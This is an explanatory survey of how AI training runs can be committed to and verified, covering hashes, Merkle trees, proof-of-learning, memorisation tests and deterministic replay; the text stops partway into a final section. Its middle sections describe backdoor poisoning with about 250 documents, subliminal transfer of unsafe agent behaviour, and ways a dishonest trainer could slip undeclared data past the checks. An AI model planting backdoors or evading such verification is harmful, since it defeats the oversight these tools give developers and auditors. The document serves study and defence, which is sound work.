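# Binding AI training runs through attested computing and verifiable commitments

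## What it means to bind a training run

Binding a training run means fixing in advance how a developer will train an AI model, in a way that lets others hold the developer to it. The simplest version is a published statement. Stronger versions use cryptography or special hardware so that outsiders can detect departures from the plan, or so that the developer cannot depart from it without someone else's agreement.

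### How a developer makes a model

A language model consists of weights, the numbers that training changes. Training starts from more or less random values and adjusts them over many steps. At each step the software runs a batch of data through the model, measures the error in the output and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. The training specification defines the full training process: the architecture, the data and their order, the objective, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the random seeds and the sequence of stages.

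Few developers publish all of that. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, comes close for six models. The largest has about 375 billion weights. In pretraining, it learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, over some 450,000 steps. Mid-training continued the same task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Post-training then took 13.3 days, with 8.6 spent on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from demonstrations, and 4.7 on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the results and training favours whatever scored well. The team ran this stage as five separate efforts from one starting point, for skills such as search and tool use, and merged the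 five resulting sets of weights in a few minutes.

Real training runs don't proceed uniformly from start to finish. The K2 Team changed the data mix partway through pretraining, rolled the run back after sudden jumps in the error, and started mid-training from an average of four saved copies of the model. An honest developer would have broken any specification that didn't allow for these steps.

Pretraining gives a model knowledge but leaves it able to do little with that knowledge on request, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer in the right form. Reinforcement learning then reshapes attempts that the model already makes, and cannot reward one that it never makes. The safety-training stage falls somewhere in these later stages and shapes what the model will refuse and how it behaves. *Extending the Formalism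 and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a common method in which people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and an algorithm pushes the first model towards outputs that the second one scores highly.

Retraining runs more training steps on the finished weights, and it takes far less compute than the original training. Fine-tuning the largest K2-Horizon model used 330 billion tokens, about 2% of what the model had already seen. The effects can still be large. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported on its Alignment Science Blog that training on a small set of chats, in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas, cut its measured rate of "agentic misalignment" to zero. That test looks for bad conduct when a model acts on its own with software tools, which the chats did not involve. This change was an improvement,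 but presumably a developer could also use retraining to remove a good disposition, in days, even if it took much longer to build.

Retraining produces new weights and does not change the record of the original run, so even a flawless proof about that run does not cover the retrained model.

### The cryptographic vocabulary

A **hash** is a short fingerprint of data. Changing one comma in a training file of several terabytes produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash.

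A **commitment** is a published value that fixes data or a recipe in advance without necessarily revealing it. *ZKBoost* (2026), a paper on proving how a decision-tree model was trained, describes a commitment as binding the prover to a value that stays hidden from the verifier. For example, a developer might publish in January a hash of its training specification combined with a secret random string, which prevents anyone from working out the specification by trial and error. In June, the developer gives the specification and the string to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one.

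A **Merkle tree** extends this to large collections. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the hashes in pairs, repeating until a single value, the root, remains. To show that one document belongs to a committed set of a billion, the developer reveals that document and about 30 hashes, and keeps everything else private.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put these parts together into one published value:

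h = H( H(specification) ∥ MerkleRoot(dataset) ∥ MerkleRoot(w₀) )

H is the hash function, w₀ is the starting weights, and ∥ joins values end to end. If the recipe, one training document or one starting weight changes, h no longer matches. Until something ties h to computation that took place, it amounts to "a signed declaration of intent".

The **prover**, such as a developer, claims that a training run went as stated, and the **verifier**, such as an auditor, checks the claim. According to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), a useful check should very probably accept a true report and reject a false one, using much less compute than repeating the run. The paper's verifier works from a transcript that contains the data, the code and a series of checkpoints.

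A **checkpoint** is a saved copy of the weights, often with the optimiser's internal state, at one point in a run. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, mainly to go back to when something went wrong, and kept roughly one in twenty for longer.

An **attestation** is a report, signed by hardware, that identifies the code running on that hardware. For example, a chip might sign a statement that the program with a certain hash produced certain weights from a certain input. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes such attestations. They can come from a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner.

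Allen and colleagues promise that a correctly constructed program on these machines does what its instructions tell it to do. All the tools above offer the same modest guarantee. They can show that a developer followed a training recipe, but a bad recipe passes every check if the developer follows it faithfully.

### Three strengths of binding

The weakest way to bind a training run is a public promise. For example, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says that the company has internal mechanisms meant to prevent its own official channels from training and deploying Claude in harmful ways, and that it hopes to make its conduct easier for outsiders to trust. Even if the promise is sincere, an outsider cannot tell from the document what the mechanisms are or whether they have worked.

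Voluntary statements also tend to specify very little. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the public documentation of 41 language models, or groups of related models, against 24 yes-or-no criteria on pretraining. The median score was 6, and none met all 24. Scores did not reliably improve with new releases. They fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family and rose in six. For the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the score fell from 6 to 5, then 4, then 3. A low score means thin documentation, not a broken promise, and the audit excluded fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it provides no direct evidence about safety training. Thin documentation still matters, because nobody can check whether a developer followed a plan it never described.

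A verifying design makes a departure detectable. *OVIG* (2026) is one such design, for a customer who pays another firm to train a model. The provider posts Merkle commitments to a blockchain, a shared public record that the provider cannot alter afterwards. After training ends, a random draw selects the stretches of the run that a committee will check, so the provider cannot know beforehand which stretches it must carry out honestly.

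This kind of detection protects the customer by deterring cheating. Choi and colleagues assume a cheat who will lie only when confident of getting away with it, and *OVIG* assumes participants who maximise their expected payoff. If there is no penalty, or a bigger threat outweighs it, a verifying design records a departure from the agreed training run but does not prevent it.

An enforcing design aims to make the departure impossible, or possible only with others' consent. For example, chips could be designed not to start a training job until an outside party approves it. The worry is that this party would have power over the developer because it could withhold approval. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list the centralisation of power among the possible harms of verification. They urge caution with any verification mechanism that is also an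 enforcement tool, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe part of their proposal as "enforceable". In that part, the developer commits to a ceiling, for instance on total computation, and every later proof includes a running count that must stay below it. A developer that exceeds the ceiling can no longer produce a valid proof, but nothing in the protocol stops its chips from running. This makes it a verifying design, however strong the proof, so the word "enforceable" can mislead.

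### The audiences for the published work

Much of this literature addresses regulators and future treaty inspectors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start from the European Union's AI Act, which applies extra rules to models above a threshold of training computation and relies on developers to report their own figures. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) covers agreements between states and outlines a scheme that uses special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that all sides have checked. Baker and colleagues also write for states, and consider only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. They give the inspector two tasks, which are to confirm that developers describe their declared computing accurately and that no undeclared computing happens elsewhere. Commitments and proofs mostly help with the first task. A secret retraining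 run on other machines is undeclared, so evidence about the declared run will not reveal it.

*OVIG* is meant for customers who outsource training. Other work is meant for researchers who want reproducible results. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) argue that machine learning now produces far more papers than anyone can check (one conference received 60,000 submissions this year), and that the trainer, who has the computers, should carry the burden of proof. They tested their system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, which are small compared with those of the leading developers.

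In nearly all of this work, the trainer is the suspect. Liu and Sharma assume a malicious trainer with full control over the training script, data, memory and storage. That assumption is sensible for an auditor or a customer, but it fits less well when a developer wants to keep its commitments and someone else wants it to break them. The pressure might come from a government (a possibility made familiar by the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic), an owner, or an executive acting outside the company's own rules. Could the same tools help the developer resist?

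A developer in this position benefits from making its own promise hard to break, because it can then answer a demand by saying that it can't comply, or at least can't do so quietly. The inspector may be the one making the demand, and a check that reports only to a government is little use against a demand from that government. Baker and colleagues look for methods that work even when a state is determined to conceal a violation, and they consider how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression. But the inspectors in their scheme act for other states, and a domestic dispute may not involve any inspectors of that kind.

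How much detection helps also depends on secrecy. A cheating trainer always hides, but a government may make its demand publicly, and then detection adds little to what people already know. Detection could help a lot against a secret order or an executive who bypasses colleagues.

### Improper demands

As a working definition, an improper demand is a demand to train or retrain a model in a way that breaks the law, due process or the developer's public commitments. An order from an official with no legal authority to give it would break the law. An executive who starts a training run without the approvals company rules require would violate due process. An owner's demand to drop a safety-training stage the company has publicly promised to keep would break a commitment, even if no statute forbids it.

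People disagree about which demands qualify, and the definition does not settle this. Askell and colleagues give one developer's view. They consider regulation that binds Anthropic a legitimate influence on its decisions, and they consider it illegitimate for insiders to try to bypass the official process for deciding how to train Claude. To judge uses of power more generally, they ask whether the process is widely recognised as fair, whether the power is subject to courts, elections or a free press, and whether the action is done openly.

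The hardest case is probably a valid law that requires training the developer has publicly promised not to do. The definition classifies that demand as improper because complying would break a commitment. Many people would object that no company should be able to exempt itself from a law by making a promise. Others would answer that laws can themselves remove checks on power, a possibility that Askell and colleagues raise.

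No mechanism will distinguish these cases by itself. A comparison of hashes gives the same result whether the new training data remove a dangerous flaw or a refusal that someone found inconvenient. Developers need to fix flaws after release, and Askell and colleagues insist that people must keep the ability to correct a model whose values turn out to be wrong. A binding strong enough to stop every retraining would also stop these repairs, so any workable version has to include a way to change the plan and specify who may use it.

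## What the developer commits to before the run

The published value h covers the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also define a longer version with a fourth part, a list of policy claims:

h = H( H(specification) ∥ MerkleRoot(w₀) ∥ MerkleRoot(dataset) ∥ H(claims) )

The claims are promises about the whole run, and later proofs are used to check them as it proceeds. Besides the ceiling on computation, a developer might promise not to use reinforcement learning, or to ensure that a named classifier flags less than some share of the documents.

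| Part | What it fixes | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Training specification | Architecture, optimiser, seeds, numerical precision, rule for drawing batches | One hash |
| Starting weights | Every weight before the first step | A Merkle root |
| Dataset | Every training document and its position | A Merkle root |
| Policy claims | Limits on computation, steps, kinds of training and flagged data | The limits themselves |

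The specification is a structured, machine-readable file. It covers details as small as the order in which chips add numbers, because computers round at each addition and a different order can give a slightly different result. The checking program rejects any operation that the file format doesn't include. Outsiders can still work out the model's number of layers and rough size from the public record.

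Developers don't write their training code in this format, so they would need a converter. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the converter among 13 open problems and expect a faulty converter to make honest runs fail, not to let dishonest ones pass.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) takes a simpler approach, borrowed from software security. The developer records dataset and code versions, software libraries, optimiser settings and hashed seeds, then signs the list and ties it to the fingerprint of the released model. Anyone who downloads the model can confirm that the list belongs to that exact file, but not that it is accurate, because the developer could have signed a false list.

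### Eight documents and one root

With eight documents, d₁ to d₈, the developer hashes each one to get h₁ to h₈, then hashes these in pairs, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∥ h₂), and likewise for h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. Another round gives h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈. Hashing those two together gives the root, which is the only value the developer publishes.

Suppose an auditor asks whether d₆ belongs to the dataset. The developer hands over d₆ and three hashes: h₅, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄. The auditor then computes:

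- h₆ = H(d₆)
- h₅₆ = H(h₅ ∥ h₆)
- h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆ ∥ h₇₈)
- root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ∥ h₅₆₇₈)

If the result matches the published root, d₆ was in the committed dataset. Sixteen documents would take four hashes, and each further doubling adds one.

This check leaks a little information, because an auditor who guesses the exact text of d₅ can confirm the guess against h₅. A secret random string prevents this, as it does for the specification. Checking the hashes inside a zero-knowledge proof also prevents it.

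What the developer hashes also matters. The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) builds its root from document identifiers. Unless each identifier is a hash of the document's text, someone could later replace the text without changing the identifier or the root.

The three hashes show that d₆ is in the tree, but an ordinary Merkle tree provides no equally short proof that another document is absent. Liu and Sharma let a verifier who has the model and the training data check for both presence and absence.

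Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, considers a bank that suspects another company of training on its customer records. The bank and the company each commit to their data, and an auditor checks every training sample against the bank's set without seeing the underlying records. Each check takes 4.5 milliseconds and requires 20 kilobytes of proof, however large the dataset. Checking a billion documents would therefore take about 52 days on one machine and require 20 terabytes of proof. Sharma tested only small regression models. The company also makes two separate commitments, and the scheme assumes, but does not enforce, that they describe the same data.

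### Order and seed

Two developers can train on the same documents and get different models, because the result depends on the starting weights and the order of the documents. These differences can affect safety. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers trained models on 1,200 records of another model's actions and measured how often the trained models chose destructive commands. In one run, removing a single record raised the rate from 8.8% to 27.8%. The paper treats this jump as a sign of how much results vary with the random seed.

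A dishonest trainer can also exploit this freedom. Choi and colleagues discuss published attacks in which the trainer chooses convenient starting weights, or arranges the data to push the weights towards a chosen target. The trainer could then show an auditor an innocent dataset that appears to lead to the released model.

Their defence is to take most of the choice away. The trainer must calculate the seed from the dataset:

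s = H( H(d₁) ∥ H(d₂) ∥ … ∥ H(dₐ) ∥ r )

Here a is the number of documents and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks, so that several experiments can use the same data. Public random-number generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one bit of one document changes s, and with it both the weights and the order. The trainer can't tailor a document to the weights it will update, because those weights depend on the finished dataset. A verifier can recompute s from the document hashes alone, then use signs of memorisation in the checkpoints to test whether training followed the order set by s.

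The number r still leaves about 4.3 billion possible seeds. A developer could train privately with several of them, pick the model it likes best, then commit to that model's seed and repeat the run for the record. This would be very expensive when pretraining a large model, but much less so when fine-tuning.

In the scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer commits to the starting weights directly. This fixes the weights but doesn't show where they came from, so a developer could commit to weights it had already trained on undisclosed data, and the later proofs would still be valid. The paper leaves proof of their origin to a future version. Under the rule of Choi and colleagues, a verifier can recompute the starting weights from s and so detect such a substitution, but only when training starts from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of an earlier run, so a verifier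 can learn little about the model from a commitment to fine-tuning unless there is also a record of that earlier run.

Developers often don't have all their data at the start. Choi and colleagues allow for this by calculating a new seed for each new dataset, provided each one is large enough to stop the trainer from searching through possible orders. This method would suit a developer who changes the data mix partway through pretraining, but it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates training data during the run.

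### Mix, content and objective

A developer can state a data mix quite precisely. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) binds the dataset to a manifest that lists its sources, preprocessing and licences, along with quotas for each pass through the data. The system then selects batches by a method that a verifier can check, and it can also hide which documents it selected. For example, a manifest might limit medical forums to 10% of the examples in each pass. A run that exceeds the quota can't produce a valid proof.

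The count is only as accurate as the labels. Someone has to decide that a document comes from a medical forum, or that its licence permits training. The commitment stops the developer from changing the label later, but it doesn't show that the label was right.

Claims about content have a similar weakness. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would draw random documents from the committed dataset, run a public classifier on them inside the proof, and use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the share it would flag in the whole dataset. Under this inequality, the chance that a random sample of n documents understates the true share by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). If ε is one percentage point and the acceptable risk is one in a million, the sample must contain about 69,000 documents, whatever the size of the dataset.

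That is a modest sample for a dataset with billions of documents, and it supports the precise claim that this classifier would flag no more than, say, 2% of them. It doesn't show that the classifier detects the material people are worried about.

Some training objectives are easy to specify. If a model earns a reward when its program passes a set of tests, the developer can put the tests and the reward rule in the specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with this kind of reinforcement learning, which their protocol doesn't yet cover. Under their proposal, the developer would also commit to the random seeds used to generate the model's attempts, since the attempts themselves don't exist yet. The seeds and the weights together determine what the model writes.

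A reward model is harder to commit to because it is itself a product of training. The proposal gives it a separate commitment, which the specification of the main run cites. A developer who trained the reward model on people's rankings can also commit to those rankings and to the raters' instructions. But an instruction to prefer the more honest answer still depends on what each rater thought was honest. A developer who promises to train an honest model can commit to particular examples, a particular scorer and a number of steps, but checking the hash can't establish whether those amount to honesty, which is a matter of judgement.

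### From a faithful run to a good model

A bad recipe passes every check, and the developer may not know it is bad if the committed data contain something harmful that nobody noticed.

Very little harmful data may be enough to give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to try to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger phrase.

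The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the models with 13 billion weights. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

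The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they used poisoned examples to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The model behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests could easily miss the problem.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might take more data. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The team didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training.

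Still, a commitment offers no protection against this kind of attack. The Merkle root covers the 250 poisoned documents along with all the others, and an honest developer would prove that it had trained on them. The content check described above would probably miss them too. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, a model with 13 billion weights would have trained on about 155 million documents. A random sample of 69,000 would include a poisoned document only about one time in ten. Even if the classifier recognised it, one flagged document would be far below a 2% limit.

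A dishonest developer could also add a few hundred undeclared documents. This would depart from the plan, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't catch such small additions.

### What a filter can certify

Checking every document avoids the sampling problem, but the filter still has to recognise which documents are harmful. Some experiments suggest that it sometimes can't do this from a document's text, even in principle. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told one model to love cats and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model sometimes showed the same love of cats, even though its fine-tuning data contained no mention of cats for a filter to remove.

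Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. In one test, the second model named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time without one. The rate before any training was 8.9%.

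Other work has found similar transfer through ordinary language and records of actions. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models picked up preferences from faithful paraphrases of text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18 when the text contradicted the preference. Most of the evidence for this kind of transfer comes from pairs of the same model, and results across different models are mixed.

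The experiment on destructive commands also tested a filter that judged the meaning of each record. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* reports that the filter removed one of the 1,200 records and the behaviour still transferred, at an average rate of 41.8% compared with 35.5% before. But when the first model was destructive only after a trigger phrase, the models trained on its records didn't inherit the behaviour.

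These experiments give a reason not to treat training data passing a filter as proof that the resulting model will behave well, especially where one model has written the training data for another version of itself. They don't show that hidden traits are common in the training data of leading models.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that if a perfect filter leaves only safe training data, drawn independently of the harmful data, the finished weights contain no information about the excluded sample. Even with such a filter, the proof does not limit how easily someone could train the model on harmful material afterwards.

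The paper supports this with an experiment comparing models trained with and without filtering. As expected, the unfiltered model learned the harmful material faster in later training. But rescaling some of the weights reversed the ranking, even though it left the model's outputs unchanged. So a developer can certify that it left certain data out, but not that the knowledge would be hard to restore through later training.

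### Tracing a flaw later

A fixed record can help auditors investigate problems discovered after the run. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any function of the committed data and weights, including one they hadn't thought of before the run. For example, if researchers discover a poisoned web page a year after a model's release, an auditor could ask whether the page was in the training data or how many documents came from the same site.

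In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend combining filters with auditable records of which data a developer used and where the data came from. They note that poison becomes harder to find by sampling or manual inspection as datasets grow. A record of sources gives investigators a place to start.

The record may also help investigators find hidden traits. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied datasets that still passed on a bias after filters had removed every explicit reference to it. They tried to identify the topic of the bias by comparing the text with clean examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, their method scored 0.83 when they knew which model had generated the data and 0.46 when they didn't. A record that names the model behind any synthetic data is therefore considerably more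 useful than one that contains only the text. Investigators could also test that model directly.

Finding the examples responsible for a behaviour is more difficult. Data attribution methods try to estimate how much each training example contributed to it, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) finds that they cannot reliably filter out subliminal learning.

The record can also help show when a model acquired a flaw. If the weights from the committed run already have the flaw, it came from the recipe or the starting weights. If they don't, later training probably introduced it. This is useful to a developer that suspects someone has retrained its model without permission.

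These commitments depend on someone keeping the data and the weights. Nobody can reconstruct a document from a Merkle root, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a frozen public record doesn't show that the developer still has the private material behind it. Under their protocol, a developer that can't produce a sampled item fails the check, which penalises it for deleting data but doesn't recover the data for investigators.

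## Checking a run by replaying parts of it

A verifier can check whether a developer kept to its commitment by loading a saved copy of the weights, running the next stretch of training with the committed data and settings, and comparing the result with the next saved copy. Checking a whole run this way would take as much computation as the run itself. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. A replay check therefore covers only some of the steps. The published methods differ mainly in how the verifier picks those steps and how closely the results have to match.

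### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version designed for disputes over stolen models. A thief has the final weights, but only the real owner has a record of how training reached them. The method also suits a firm that spreads its training over computers it doesn't control.

The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals. For every step, it also records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. It then encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp.

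The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have started from random values, the verifier uses a statistical test to compare each layer with the declared random distribution. In the experiments, weights that started out random failed this test after an average of seven training steps on one network and after a single step on another. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.

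For each pass through the dataset, the verifier then ranks the stretches between saved copies by how far the weights moved, and replays the top few. Honest training usually moves the weights gradually, so Jia and colleagues expected a forged record to contain some unusually big jumps.

The replayed weights W′ won't exactly match the recorded weights W, because hardware introduces small errors. The verifier accepts a stretch if

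distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

The threshold δ has to be larger than the gap between two honest repeats of the same stretch, but well below the distance between two models that separate parties trained from scratch.

Jia and colleagues measured how far repeated training drifts from the original run on small image classifiers. On a scale where two separately trained models are 1 apart, repeating one training step of a network called ResNet-20 gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating all 78,000 steps gave an error of about 0.96, even with the same starting weights, data order and settings. An honest repeat of the whole run was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model, so the verifier has to compare short stretches.

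Shorter stretches require more storage, since the trainer must save more copies of the weights. Saving once per pass often requires no extra storage, because many developers do that anyway. But then each pass contains only one stretch, and a verifier who replays the largest stretch in every pass repeats the entire run. With ten saved copies per pass, the verifier would repeat a tenth of the run and the trainer would store ten times as much. The verifier would still need almost every training image, because the trainer shuffles the data for each pass and the replayed stretches would eventually include nearly all of the images.

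Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computation as honest training. Later researchers forged such proofs with much less computation by exploiting the tolerance for hardware noise.

One of those papers, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), shares several authors with the original. It concludes that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning, and it identifies two gaps. The first is that, without a precise model of how hardware noise affects training, a verifier can't choose the threshold δ that best separates honest steps from false ones.

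The second gap is that a thief might use the finished weights to construct a valid training path, since many paths may lead to the same model. The scheme is secure only if knowing the final weights doesn't make a valid path easier to construct, and whether that is true is an open problem in learning theory. Fang and colleagues found no practical attack that used this gap. They suggested that commitments made in advance, particularly to the dataset, were a promising approach.

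### Signs of memorisation

Choi and colleagues took that route in their "proof-of-training-data" protocol, which ties the random seed to the dataset. Proof-of-learning only had to resist forgers who spend less computation than the original run, while this protocol is meant to resist forgers with any feasible amount of computation, including more than the original run used. They call the protocol a set of heuristics, and it has no proof of security.

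They consider replay the most reliable test but say it takes too much compute to use widely. A test that needs less compute covers every segment between checkpoints, and the verifier replays only the segments that look suspicious.

The cheap test relies on memorisation. Just after a model trains on a document, it predicts that document slightly better than similar documents it hasn't seen. For a document d and weights W, the test calculates

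M(d, W) = average error on held-out documents − error on d

A high M suggests that the model recently trained on d. The effect peaks at the first checkpoint after training on d, then fades. If a developer says the model trained on certain documents between the sixth and seventh checkpoints, M should jump for those documents at the seventh. If it doesn't, the developer may have made up the checkpoint or used other data.

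The verifier can use the same idea to estimate how much declared data the developer skipped. The verifier first finds the range containing the lowest 10% of changes in M for the held-out documents. If the developer trained on a segment's documents, few of them should fall in that range. If 2% of them do, the developer skipped at most about 20% of the segment, because about 10% of skipped documents would fall there, just as 10% of held-out documents do.

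The tests used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and published checkpoints from the Pythia models, which have up to 1 billion weights. The new checks used 1% of the documents in each segment and took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any replay. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but it weakened towards the end of training as the learning rate fell.

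The memorisation test can miss undeclared training data, because a verifier can only check for memorisation of documents it knows about. If the developer trains on everything it declared and adds other data, the declared documents still show the expected pattern. Choi and colleagues report this limitation themselves, and Liu and Sharma later confirmed in a direct comparison that the test doesn't reliably detect added data.

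Replay can detect added data. In one experiment, adding 5% computer code to a single segment of web text produced a clear mismatch when the verifier retrained that segment. But the verifier has to know which segments to replay. A few random replays will probably catch additions spread over much of the run, and a large addition in one place makes the weights move noticeably further than usual. A modest addition to a few segments can escape both checks.

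This is a serious weakness if the concern is improper retraining. The memorisation test is good at detecting when a provider has skipped work to save money, but someone who wants to change a model's behaviour is more likely to add training than to leave it out.

The protocol also requires the developer to show the verifier its data, weights and code, a disclosure that cryptographic proofs can avoid. The verifier also needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run. For very expensive or proprietary systems, Choi and colleagues suggest the developer could retrain a chosen segment itself and save more frequent checkpoints. The verifier would test these in the same way, and the two would repeat this process until the remaining pieces were small enough to replay.

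### Why honest machines disagree

All of these checks would be simpler if an honest replay gave exactly the same weights. The verifier could compare two hashes, and there would be no tolerance for a forger to exploit.

The obstacle is rounding, which makes a sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101, though it has made no mistake in either case.

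A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, divides each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. Types of GPU differ in how many processing units and how much fast memory they have, so they divide the work differently and add the numbers in a different order. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, could repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU, but got a different trained model when they moved the run to another type, even with the same software, seed and data order.

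Software libraries offer settings that remove some of the randomness. In 2021, Jia and colleagues found that these settings slowed training considerably and reduced ResNet-20's accuracy by more than one percentage point. In their tests, the settings roughly halved the error from repeating that network's whole run but made no difference for a larger network. The overheads for determinism reported in 2026 are much lower, at 1.6% to 8.2%.

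That is probably practical for a developer that controls its own hardware and can give the verifier access to the same kind. It doesn't help a verifier with a different type of GPU, because these settings generally make results reproducible only on GPUs of the same type.

Srivastava and colleagues get different types of GPU to produce the same results by calculating with more digits than the final model needs, then rounding after each layer of the network. Small differences usually appear only in the extra digits, so rounding removes them. Rounding fails when the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if both machines round to whole numbers and one has 2.4999 while the other has 2.5001, they get 2 and 3.

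To prevent this, the trainer logs which way it rounded each value that was far enough from its rounded result, and therefore closer to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. The auditor copies those choices. For every other value, the trainer records that the auditor should round its own number without copying a direction, because copying could introduce an error. For example, if the trainer rounds 1.9999 up to 2 and the auditor has 2.0001, copying "round up" would give the auditor 3 instead of 2.

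With this log, three different NVIDIA GPUs produced identical weights throughout tests that covered the full training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuning of a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, a tiny fraction of the logged values, but nobody could tell in advance which ones it would need.

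The trainer therefore has to log far more than the auditor uses. The GPT-2 log took about 20 megabytes after compression for each 512-token step. At that rate, a log for K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens would fill roughly 600 petabytes, even if the model were as small as GPT-2. The method also hadn't yet been adapted to training spread over many machines, which is how developers train all large models.

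### Settling a dispute

Exact results let people settle a dispute about a long run by repeating a very small part of it. Srivastava and colleagues adapt a procedure from blockchain research. Their approach is called "optimistic" because the client accepts the trainer's model by default and calls in an auditor only if something seems wrong.

The auditor repeats the training, and both the trainer and the auditor hash the weights at each checkpoint and put the hashes in a Merkle tree. If the two roots match, the trainer followed the specification. If they don't, the two sides compare hashes further down the tree, each time following the earliest branch where they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, it takes ten rounds to find two neighbouring checkpoints where the first matches and the second doesn't. A judge with little computing power can then replay that one interval and decide who is right.

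The procedure holds both the auditor and the trainer to account. An auditor that claims a model is faulty has to identify a specific interval that the judge can check, and a trainer that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

Security depends on at least one auditor being honest. A dishonest trainer might use the rounding log to try to influence the result, but it could choose only among models that correct training might have produced. Srivastava and colleagues think this choice is too narrow to plant a particular backdoor, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

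The judge has to do little computation, but the auditor has to repeat the entire run at somewhat more than its original cost. A university could do this for a small fine-tuning job. Only governments and rival developers could do it for the pretraining of a leading model, and the auditor would also need access to the weights.

### Allowing for the difference

The verification system in *OVIG*, published in June 2026, measures how much the results of honest runs differ across machines and rejects anything outside that range, rather than trying to make the machines' results match.

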